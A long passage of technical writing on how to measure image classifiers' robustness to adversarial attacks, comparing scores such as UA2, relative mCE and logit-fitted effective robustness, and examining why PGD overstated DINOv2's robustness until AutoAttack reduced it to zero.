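Other benchmarks still score models against a reference. In *MultiRobustBench*, the "competitiveness ratio" measures how close a model comes to the best one in the comparison set, much as UAR measures how close it comes to adversarial training. This helps when attacks differ in difficulty, but neither reference depends on the clean accuracy of the model under test.

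UA2 leaves clean accuracy in completely. If the attacks were weak enough to do nothing, UA2 would simply equal clean accuracy.

### Attack success rate and the retained share

One way to take out the images that a model gets wrong from the start is to ignore them. The attack success rate does this. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, define it as:

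attack success rate = images right before the attack and wrong after it / images right before the attack

A lower success rate is better for the defender. Many papers publish only the two accuracies, without results for each image. A reader can then estimate the success rate by subtracting the retained share (accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy) from 100%. Model A's retained share of 15% gives an estimated success rate of 85%.

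The estimated success rate is slightly too low because an alteration occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 40 of those but correctly label two that it had got wrong. The true success rate is 40/80, or 50%. Accuracy under attack is 42%, so the retained share is 42/80, or 52.5%, and the estimated success rate is 47.5%. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the estimate was 3.1 points too low on average across 36 models and 19 types of alteration. Their alterations were not optimised against the models. A white-box attacker has no reason to correct a model's mistakes, so the error should be smaller on ImageNet-UA.

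Both measures correct for images that were wrong before the attack, but not for how securely the model classified the rest. Zimmerli and colleagues tried randomly changing colour saturation, which few people would find confusing. Four of their models had clean accuracies below 65%, and these lost between 6.6% and 8.3% of their correct answers. Six models had clean accuracies above 86%, and these lost 0.8% to 1.2%. A likely reason is that a weaker classifier gets more of its correct answers by a narrow margin, so a small change to the image is enough to make them wrong. The pattern has exceptions, such as SigLIP 2, a large image-text model that had 74.1% clean accuracy and lost 1.4%. Even so, a low attack success rate is often partly a sign of high clean accuracy. Zimmerli and colleagues left out clean accuracy when they fitted success rates to dataset size and model size, so their fit can't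 separate the effect of clean accuracy from that of the data.

The retained share has the same problem on ImageNet-UA. The table lists seven ConvNeXt models from Kaufmann and colleagues' results in order of clean accuracy. The number in each name is the model's parameter count in millions. All seven were trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Model | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
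| ConvNeXt-V1-28M | 82.1% | 5.1 | 6.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-28.6M | 83.0% | 9.8 | 11.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V1-89M | 83.8% | 9.7 | 11.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V1-198M | 84.3% | 10.6 | 12.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-89M | 84.9% | 14.9 | 17.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-198M | 85.8% | 19.1 | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 17.7 | 20.5% |

(One passage in the paper gives 19.1 for V2-huge, but its eight separate results average 17.7.)

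From the first row to the last, clean accuracy rises by 4.2 points and the retained share more than triples. The models differ in size, and the V2 versions add self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer, but none was trained on a larger dataset. If V2-huge had also been trained on a billion web images, a reader who trusted the retained share would probably have attributed the improvement to those images.

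V2-huge does retain a larger share of its correct answers under attack than the small V1 model. But among the models in this table, that share rises with clean accuracy, so a higher share can't show that a particular model does better than its clean accuracy predicts.

### Subtracting clean error: mCE and relative mCE

Researchers studying ordinary image damage met this problem earlier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five severities each. Nobody optimises these corruptions against the model, so the test measures average rather than worst-case performance. Its scores use error rates, so lower is better.

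For corruption c, the corruption error is the model's total error over the five severities divided by that of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network:

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), with s running from 1 to 5

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the mean over all 15 corruptions, times 100. AlexNet serves as a reference, much like ATA in the UAR formula, but it is a weak reference instead of a strong one. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do, even one with 100% error, which would turn the mCE into a plain average. Like UAR and UA2, the mCE does not remove the effect of clean accuracy.

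The relative mCE is their attempt to take it out. It subtracts each network's clean error before dividing:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

Subtracting clean error can reverse which model looks more robust, as JPEG compression shows. AlexNet's average error on compressed images is 60.7% and ResNet-50's is about 47%, which gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 77. But AlexNet already gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, so compression adds about 17 points to its error. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean images wrong, so compression adds about 23 points. Its relative corruption error is therefore 132, worse than AlexNet's 100, even though it labels more of the compressed images correctly.

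The next table gives both scores for several networks. The last two rows are the pair of ResNeXt-101s that Orhan tested.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.1% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 79.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |
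| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d), ImageNet-1K only | 79.3% | 66.6 | 91.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d), about a billion photos | 82.2% | 51.7 | 65.6 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean accuracy rose by almost 20 points and the mCE improved by 23, but the relative mCE got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the apparent progress and that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed. They also found networks with better corruption robustness, such as DenseNet-121, which is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but beats it on both scores.

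Pretraining on a billion photos lowered the relative mCE by 25.5 points. The two ResNeXt-101s trained without those photos differ by 11.0 points at almost the same clean accuracy, so the gain is more than twice the difference between two similar designs. This is fairly good evidence that the photos helped with random corruption. The benefit doesn't carry over to deliberate attacks. Under a 50-step PGD attack, Orhan measured 0.0% accuracy without the photos and 0.1% with them.

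*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) still lists the mCE and its relative version as the basic metrics for robustness to corruption. They are poor substitutes for a test against attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that adversarial training against L2 attacks worsened a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 89.0 but improved its UA2 from 1.6 to 13.9.

Subtraction also favors bad classifiers, because their accuracy has less room to fall. A program that labels every picture "black swan" has the same error rate on clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is zero, far better than any network in the table. Strong attacks create a similar problem with real models. Under the medium JPEG attack, ConvNeXt-V2-large falls from 87.3% to zero and ResNet-50 from 76.1% to zero. ResNet-50 looks more robust because its drop is 11 points smaller, but the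 drop is smaller only because its clean accuracy was lower.

### What the corrections assume

Each way of handling clean accuracy relies on a guess about how accuracy under attack should change with it. Comparing raw UA2 scores is right if accuracy under attack doesn't change with clean accuracy, dividing by clean accuracy is right if the two rise in proportion, and subtracting it is right if they rise point for point.

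ConvNeXt-V1-28M has 82.1% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 5.1, while ConvNeXt-V2-huge has 86.3% and 17.7. With no correction for clean accuracy, the predicted UA2 for V2-huge is 5.1. The prediction is 5.4 if UA2 grows in proportion to clean accuracy, and 9.3 if it grows point for point. The actual UA2 is at least eight points above all three predictions. Someone could mistake this surplus for the benefit of extra data, but neither model had any. Between these two models, UA2 rose by three points for each point of clean accuracy.

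A steeper fixed rule would not work either. Between ResNet-50 (76.1% clean accuracy, UA2 of 1.6) and ConvNeXt-V1-28M (UA2 of 5.1), UA2 rises by only about 0.6 points per point of clean accuracy. Subtraction would predict a UA2 of 7.6 for the ConvNeXt, so here the same correction produces a shortfall instead of a surplus. The rate has to come from data on models in the relevant range of accuracy, which is why a curve is fitted to baseline models.

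The choice of correction can even decide which model comes out ahead. These five models are all from the main results of Kaufmann and colleagues, and the drop is clean accuracy minus UA2:

| Model | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Retained share | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | **27.7** | 32.2% | 58.4 |
| ViT-base, L∞ adversarial training | 76.8% | 25.8 | **33.6%** | 51.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 17.7 | 20.5% | 68.6 |
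| ResNet-50, L2 adversarial training | 56.1% | 13.9 | 24.8% | **42.2** |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 1.6 | 2.1% | 74.5 |

DINOv2 has the highest UA2, the adversarially trained ViT-base has the highest retained share, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 has the smallest drop. A paper could truthfully call any of the three the most robust, depending on the score it uses. If it also reports the separate accuracies, readers can calculate the other scores.

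| Score | What it adjusts for | What happens to clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UAR, mUAR (2019) | Attack difficulty, by dividing by ATA | Stays in |
| UA2 (2023) | Nothing | Stays in |
| Attack success rate | Images that were wrong before the attack | Those images drop out, but more accurate models still tend to have lower rates |
| Retained share | Roughly the same, from published accuracies | Divided out, which is right only if the two accuracies rise in proportion |
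| mCE | Corruption difficulty, by dividing by AlexNet's error | Stays in |
| Relative mCE | Corruption difficulty and clean error | Subtracted, which is right only if the two accuracies rise point for point |

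## Predicting the score from clean accuracy

UA2 rises slowly with clean accuracy among weak classifiers and quickly among strong ones, so a good prediction has to let the rate vary. The standard method comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), in which Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They fitted a curve to ordinary models and measured every other model's effective robustness relative to that curve.

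### The formula

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write out the prediction β and the effective robustness ρ like this:

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's clean accuracy and acc₂ is its accuracy under the changed conditions, in this case its UA2. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. To find w and b, the tester converts both accuracies of every baseline model to logits and fits a straight line by least squares.

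A straight line fitted to raw percentages eventually predicts accuracies below 0% and above 100%. The logit scale avoids this by stretching the two ends of the range. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has 1.39, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. Going from 98% to 99% is therefore about as large a step on this scale as going from 83% to 91%, and both roughly halve the number of errors.

Taori and colleagues chose logits because they gave the best fits. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compares three scales for predicting ImageNet models' accuracy on a new test set. R², the share of the variation the fitted line accounts for, was 0.984 with raw percentages, 0.995 with the probit (a similar transformation based on the normal distribution) and 0.996 with the logit. The choice of scale matters more for UA2, because many of its scores are close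 to zero.

The points may not form a line on any scale. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found that the points fell very close to a line for many changes of test data, but not all. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation stays curved even after a probit transformation when the training data contain spurious correlations, such as a background that usually accompanies one class. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that two straight segments on raw percentages fit ImageNet models almost exactly as well as one probit line, so the probit line's good fit may be partly luck.

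Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that other researchers had selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so Taori's team had to fit the two ranges separately. A tester should plot the baseline models to check that a single line fits them before using it to predict scores.

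### Which models belong in the baseline

The baseline should be fitted only to models without the feature under study. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 "standard" models, which were trained only on the ImageNet-1K training set and were not designed for robustness. They left out 30 models trained on extra data. Including those models would have pulled the line towards them and made their effective robustness look smaller.

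The baseline models should vary in architecture and size, because fitting the line requires a wide range of clean accuracies. They can include self-supervised models pretrained only on ImageNet-1K images, since the question is about the scale of the data. The baseline must exclude adversarially trained models, which combine low clean accuracy with high accuracy under attack and would flatten the line or even reverse its slope.

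### What extra data did in Taori's testbed

Extra training data sometimes helped on natural changes of test data. The clearest case is ImageNetV2, a set of new photos that researchers collected closely following the original ImageNet procedure. Clean accuracy predicted the standard models' results almost perfectly. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes beat its prediction by 2.1 points, and several ResNeXts pretrained on about a billion Instagram photos beat theirs by around 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection fell 0.2 points short, and five BiT-M models, pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, fell short by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

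Those gains predict little about robustness to attacks. Taori and colleagues also ran four 100-step PGD attacks, two L∞ (0.5/255 and 2/255) and two L2 (0.1 and 0.5), mostly on a tenth of the test images. Among the models outside the baseline, the correlation between robustness to these attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

Clean accuracy also predicts the PGD results much less well. Among standard models, AlexNet averaged 24.1% over the four attacks with 56.5% clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 averaged 21.2% with 76.1% clean accuracy. EfficientNet-B0 averaged 31.1%, although its clean accuracy of 76.5% was nearly the same as ResNet-50's.

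The published table allows a rough check on extra data. Between 82% and 84.3% clean accuracy, it has PGD results for nine standard models and five that used Instagram photos:

| Group | Number of models | Average PGD accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9 | 33.0% | 22.8–37.1% |
| About a billion Instagram photos | 5 | 25.1% | 21.1–30.1% |

The Instagram models did about eight points worse than standard models of similar clean accuracy. The photos may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in design. All five Instagram models are ResNeXts, while the nine standard ones are EfficientNets and NASNet-type networks. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that pretraining on a billion photos gives extra protection against Lp attacks, and it suggests that a gain on natural photos may not carry over to them.

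### Fitting the line to UA2

Nobody appears to have published a fit of this kind for UA2, so the one below is a new calculation from the figures of Kaufmann and colleagues. The baseline has nine models: the seven ImageNet-1K ConvNeXts, an ordinary ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of one training image into another. The least-squares line is:

logit(UA2) = 3.45 · logit(clean accuracy) − 7.81

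Its R² is 0.88. For the large DINOv2 model, the calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the clean accuracy of 86.1% to a logit: ln(0.861 / 0.139) = 1.82.
2. Apply the line: 3.45 × 1.82 − 7.81 = −1.52, allowing for rounding.
3. Convert back: 1 / (1 + e^1.52) = 0.180, or a predicted UA2 of 18.0.

DINOv2's actual UA2 is 27.7, so its effective robustness is 9.7 points. The same steps give a predicted UA2 of 23.9 for ConvNeXt-V2-large, which was pretrained on ImageNet-22K. Its actual UA2 is 19.2, which is 4.7 points below the prediction.

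| Model | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Predicted UA2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 1.6 | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6% | 6.1 | 3.5 | +2.6 |
| ConvNeXt-V1-28M | 82.1% | 5.1 | 7.2 | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-28.6M | 83.0% | 9.8 | 8.8 | +1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V1-89M | 83.8% | 9.7 | 10.5 | −0.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V1-198M | 84.3% | 10.6 | 11.8 | −1.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-89M | 84.9% | 14.9 | 13.6 | +1.3 |
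| ConvNeXt-V2-198M | 85.8% | 19.1 | 16.8 | +2.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 17.7 | 18.9 | −1.2 |
| **DINOv2 ViT-large** | 86.1% | 27.7 | 18.0 | **+9.7** |
| **ConvNeXt-V2-large, ImageNet-22K** | 87.3% | 19.2 | 23.9 | **−4.7** |

Both large-data models have a higher raw UA2 than every model in the baseline. However, only DINOv2 scores higher than its clean accuracy predicts, while the ImageNet-22K model scores lower.

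### How much the fit can bear

The sample has only nine models, and seven of them are closely related. One way to test the result is to recompute the two differences with a different baseline or scale.

| Fit | DINOv2: predicted | Difference | ImageNet-22K model: predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, all nine models | 18.0 | +9.7 | 23.9 | −4.7 |
| Logit, without the CutMix model | 18.7 | +9.0 | 25.9 | −6.7 |
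| Logit, without either ResNet-50 | 19.1 | +8.6 | 26.9 | −7.7 |
| Logit, four ConvNeXt-V2 models only | 18.5 | +9.2 | 23.7 | −4.5 |
| Probit, all nine models | 17.3 | +10.4 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Raw percentages, all nine models | 15.6 | +12.1 | 17.5 | +1.7 |

DINOv2's surplus is fairly stable, at 8.6 to 12.1 points, but the ImageNet-22K model's shortfall becomes a small surplus when the fit uses raw percentages instead of logits. The logit fit is preferable because its typical error on the nine baseline models is 1.6 points, compared with 2.5 for raw percentages, and because the raw line predicts a negative UA2 for any model with less than about 76% clean accuracy. Still, the change of sign means that the evidence for a real shortfall is weak.

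Part of the problem is that the prediction for the ImageNet-22K model is an extrapolation. Its clean accuracy is 87.3%, while the most accurate baseline model has 86.3%, so the prediction assumes that the line continues beyond the data. DINOv2, at 86.1%, is within the baseline range.

The line is also steep near 86% clean accuracy, where one more point of accuracy raises the predicted UA2 by more than four points. The prediction therefore depends on how the tester turns the pretrained network into a classifier. For the largest DINOv2 model, the line predicts a UA2 of 19.8 with a linear head and 31.7 with full fine-tuning. A tester who pairs the UA2 score of one version with the clean accuracy of the other could create or erase a surplus as large as DINOv2's.

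If new models vary randomly around the line as much as the baseline models do, roughly 95% of those with DINOv2's clean accuracy should score between 9 and 33. DINOv2's 27.7 is inside that range, even though no baseline model misses its prediction by more than 2.6 points. The range is this wide because the CutMix model has a UA2 of 6.1 instead of the predicted 3.5. That gap is small in points but large in proportion, and on the logit scale it is slightly larger than DINOv2's.

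Taori and colleagues would have left that model out, because they class CutMix as a robustness intervention. Without it, R² rises to 0.97 and the 95% range for DINOv2 narrows to 13–26, with its actual score just outside. Whether DINOv2 falls within the range therefore depends on whether the baseline includes this one ResNet-50. The ImageNet-22K model is within the 95% range either way. These ranges are probably too narrow, since the ConvNeXts resemble one another more than a random sample of classifiers would.

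DINOv2 differs from the baseline in architecture and training method as well as data. It is a vision transformer, and the nine baseline models are all convolutional networks. Training method alone can produce a gap larger than DINOv2's surplus. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, the self-supervised models MoCoV3 and SwAV have similar clean accuracies (74.6% and 75.3%), but their accuracies under the same mild PGD attack are 42.4% and 26.5%, a gap of 16 points.

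Swin-base, another transformer, would be useful in the baseline, but the baseline omits it because the label "IN-1K" in the results table is the only evidence that it had no extra data. Including it would have changed little, since the line predicts a UA2 of 14.9 from its clean accuracy of 85.3%, and its actual UA2 is 15.2.

Some figures in the paper by Kaufmann and colleagues are also inconsistent. One summary table gives DINOv2 an accuracy of 27.7% under the L∞ attack and a UA2 of 27.2, while the main results give 15.3% and 27.7. The main results are probably right, since DINOv2's eight scores average 27.7 and a later table repeats the 15.3%. ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 1.6 in the main results and 1.0 elsewhere. With the lower figure, the two predictions become 19.0 and 26.1. With the 19.1 that the text gives for ConvNeXt-V2-huge, they become 18.4 and 24.5. None of these changes reverses either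 result.

A larger doubt is that DINOv2's UA2 may be too high because the attacks used to measure it are too weak. Stronger L∞ attacks reduce the model's accuracy to zero.

### Where DINOv2's lead comes from

A single surplus doesn't show how much results can differ across the eight attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-huge is the natural comparison for DINOv2 because its clean accuracy is only 0.2 points higher and it was trained only on ImageNet-1K.

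| Attack | DINOv2 | ConvNeXt-V2-huge | DINOv2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2% | 24.3% | +21.9 |
| Wood | 39.7% | 21.2% | +18.5 |
| JPEG | 14.3% | 0.0% | +14.3 |
| Snow | 14.2% | 0.7% | +13.5 |
| Pixel | 17.2% | 6.6% | +10.6 |
| Gabor | 29.9% | 22.2% | +7.7 |
| Elastic | 42.6% | 42.5% | +0.1 |
| Glitch | 17.7% | 23.8% | −6.1 |

Kaleidoscope and Wood together account for half of DINOv2's total lead over ConvNeXt-V2-huge. Both attacks put a pattern on top of the picture, so part of the lead may come from tolerating clutter. Without these two attacks, DINOv2 still leads, averaging 22.7% to ConvNeXt-V2-huge's 16.0%.

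DINOv2 is as robust to Elastic, which warps the image, as a ConvNeXt of the same clean accuracy, but it is less robust to Glitch.

The ImageNet-22K model's profile is partly similar to DINOv2's. Compared with ConvNeXt-V2-huge, it is 13.2 points better on Wood, 8.9 on Pixel and 3.3 on Snow. It is no better on JPEG, and it is 2.4 points worse on Glitch and 8.2 points worse on Kaleidoscope, where DINOv2 has its biggest lead. The two large-data models share an advantage on Wood and Pixel, but two models are too few to show that the data caused it.

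Fitting a separate line for each attack would be better, but the published tables give per-attack scores for only three of the nine baseline models.

### Newer models

Both image-text and self-supervised models have improved since DINOv2 came out in 2023. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes DINOv2's successor, reports a clean accuracy of 88.4% for the new model with a linear head, and 89.1% for the image-text model SigLIP 2. It also reports that DINOv3 was the most robust to ordinary corruptions among the models it compares. Nobody appears to have published UA2 scores for either model, or for other large classifiers from 2025 and 2026. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes results for the suite's Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope attacks, but for networks that engineers retrain as new attacks appear.

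The line predicts a UA2 of 31 for DINOv3 and 36 for SigLIP 2. These predictions are little more than guesses, because the models' clean accuracies lie two to three points beyond the baseline. A headline gain could also mislead, since a DINOv3 score of 30 would beat DINOv2's 27.7 but fall slightly short of the predicted 31. A study of these models would need ImageNet-1K baselines with higher clean accuracy to avoid extrapolating the line beyond its data.

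### Does the correction hide a real benefit?

The main objection to this method is that larger datasets may raise clean accuracy and robustness together, in which case subtracting the predicted score removes the improvement that the data caused. Suppose extra data raises a classifier's clean accuracy from 84% to 87% and its UA2 from 11 to 22, and both versions lie exactly on the line. The effective robustness is then zero before and after, even though the extra data lets the classifier withstand twice as many attacks.

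The residual shows only whether larger-scale pretraining adds protection beyond what the higher clean accuracy would bring anyway, not whether it helps overall. In this example it adds none, because a better architecture that also reached 87% clean accuracy should reach a UA2 of about 22 as well.

Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy under the changed conditions minus that of the same model without the intervention, with no correction for clean accuracy. They want an intervention to do well on both measures, because either one can mislead alone. On a test with small changes between video frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. On average, they were more accurate than their low clean accuracy predicted, but less accurate than the ordinary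 network.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that if a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, developers can present ordinary progress as safety work. Across 63 adversarially trained image classifiers, the paper reports that clean accuracy has a rank correlation of 98% with accuracy on ImageNet-A, but −42% with accuracy under an L∞ PGD attack at 8/255. For the nine baseline models above, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and UA2 is 95%. Among ordinary classifiers, then, UA2 tends to rise with clean accuracy, as ImageNet-A accuracy does, so a higher UA2 alone is weak evidence of anything beyond higher clean accuracy.

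A deeper form of the objection is that better internal features may improve both scores, without clean accuracy itself protecting the model. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, adapting one ResNet-50 to the resolution of the test images raised its clean accuracy from 77.0% to 79.0% but lowered its average PGD accuracy from 20.6% to 15.3%. So the line describes how robust models with a given clean accuracy usually are, and a developer can't assume that every method that raises clean accuracy will also bring the predicted robustness. A residual of zero means that a model's robustness is typical for its clean accuracy, whatever the cause.

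Research on natural distribution shifts suggests that training on more images of the same kind raises a model's clean accuracy but not its effective robustness, the residual after accounting for clean accuracy. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet-1K, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern on several other datasets. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concludes from such results that the size of CLIP's training set can't explain its high effective robustness.

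Pretraining on a different dataset can raise effective robustness. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on ImageNet or on nature photos, fine-tuned them to identify animals in pictures from wildlife cameras, and tested them on pictures from cameras in new places. Effective robustness was about the same with 5,000 pretraining images as with no pretraining, but it was clearly higher with 25,000 and kept rising with more. The number of images mattered more than the choice of classes or the variety within each class.

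None of these experiments involved an attacker, so they can't settle how larger datasets affect UA2. They do make it reasonable to assume that extra data only moves a model along the line until solid evidence shows that it does more. DINOv2's UA2, roughly nine points above the line, may be such evidence. But the ImageNet-22K model has a higher clean accuracy than DINOv2 and a UA2 more than eight points lower, which is a reason not to credit dataset size alone.

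## Checking that a high score is not a failed attack

DINOv2's UA2 is well above what its clean accuracy predicts, but this is evidence of robustness only if the attacks worked properly. An attack can miss images that the model would misclassify, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness.

A second attack can lower the upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy below the score from either attack alone. Suppose a model classifies 30 of 100 images correctly under one attack and 25 under another. If it classifies only 10 correctly under both, its worst-case accuracy on those 100 images is at most 10%.

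The bound can also be close to one model's true robustness and far above another's. A tester who runs the same attack on two models may therefore be comparing how well the attack works on each, rather than how robust the models are.

### How the search can fail

PGD needs a gradient that points towards an error. Researchers call it gradient masking when a network's gradients don help an attacker find the adversarial examples that exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that an attacker who adapts the search to the network can often find those examples fairly easily.

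Overconfidence in the classifier can make an attack fail. A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. PGD usually changes the image to increase the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class leads its nearest rival by 20 points, p is only a few billionths below 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, so the correct class's contribution to the gradient becomes zero. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so tiny values are harmless if accurate, but rounding can make the signs wrong or turn every value into zero.

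Multiplying every class score by ten would not change any labels, so the model would be exactly as robust as before. But the correct class's lead would grow tenfold, and PGD might stop finding images that the model mislabels. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, traced such failures to rounding and to underflow, where a number becomes too small for the computer to store. Rescaling the loss to limit these numerical errors made attacks stronger on three datasets of small images.

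*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same problem in classifiers for images of ballots. The networks often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1, and two of the designs then returned zero gradients. With a third design, the results sometimes rose and sometimes fell as ε grew. A perfect search can't produce this pattern, because every alteration allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one.

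Attacks can fail because gradients are noisy, not only because they are flat. Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied a detector that uses DINOv2 to compare each patch of a photo with the most similar patch stored from a few normal photos. A slight change to the photo can change which stored patch is most similar, which makes the gradient too noisy for standard attacks. They trained a small network to imitate the comparison and used its gradients for the attack instead. Without this step, the detector could have looked much more robust than it was.

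Poor search settings can also make an attack fail. In *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), the defence reduces each picture to a few colour levels before DINOv2 processes it. The attacker can try to get around this by applying the same reduction during the search, but doing so at every step ruined the attack. DINOv2's accuracy under attack rose from 0.39% to 91.61% even with no defence in place. Belousov and colleagues avoided being misled by trying many settings and reporting the worst result for the defender.

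Some attacks fail because of software bugs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the search, even when the network labelled that image correctly and had mislabelled an earlier one.

### What AutoAttack changes

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two of the attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-T, are improved versions of PGD.

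APGD-CE keeps the cross-entropy loss but, unlike plain PGD, changes its step size during the search. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best image found so far. It runs for 100 steps.

APGD-T also replaces the loss. It pushes the image towards one particular wrong class, and repeats the search for nine different wrong classes. Its loss is the targeted Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR ("logits" here means the raw class scores):

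DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_t is the score of the target class, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Suppose the four highest scores are 12, 5, 3 and 1, the correct class has 12 and the target has 5. The loss is −7/10, or −0.7. If all the scores are ten times larger, it is −70/100, which is still −0.7. The division cancels the scale, so large scores alone can't keep the attack from finding an overconfident network's errors.

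The other two attacks are FAB-T, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat neither 50-step PGD nor AutoAttack as a true measure of robustness. AutoAttack also takes a lot of compute. Testing one large network on 1,000 images took them 5.4 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor.

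### DINOv2 under stronger L∞ attacks

In Kaufmann and colleagues' main results, PGD at 4/255 reduced the accuracy of every undefended model to 0.5% or less, except the large DINOv2 model, which scored 15.3%. They therefore attacked that model again with APGD-CE and APGD-T. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 8/255.

| Model | L∞ size | PGD | APGD-CE | APGD-CE and APGD-T |
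|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 2/255 | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 4/255 | 15.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 8/255 | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 2/255 | 46.8% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 38.9% | 37.9% | 33.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 23.9% | 22.6% | 18.4% |

The stronger attacks lowered the ResNet-50's score by 3 to 6 points but reduced DINOv2's to zero. The smaller DINOv2 ViT-base also fell to zero, from 11–12% under PGD.

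The PGD results already suggested that the attack was failing on some images. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 86.1% on clean images to 16.7% at ε = 2/255, the smallest size, but only another 2.3 points when ε quadrupled to 8/255. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about half over the same increase. If the images DINOv2 still classified correctly had only needed larger changes, quadrupling ε should have caused it to misclassify many of them. It is more likely that PGD had no useful direction to follow on those images at any ε.

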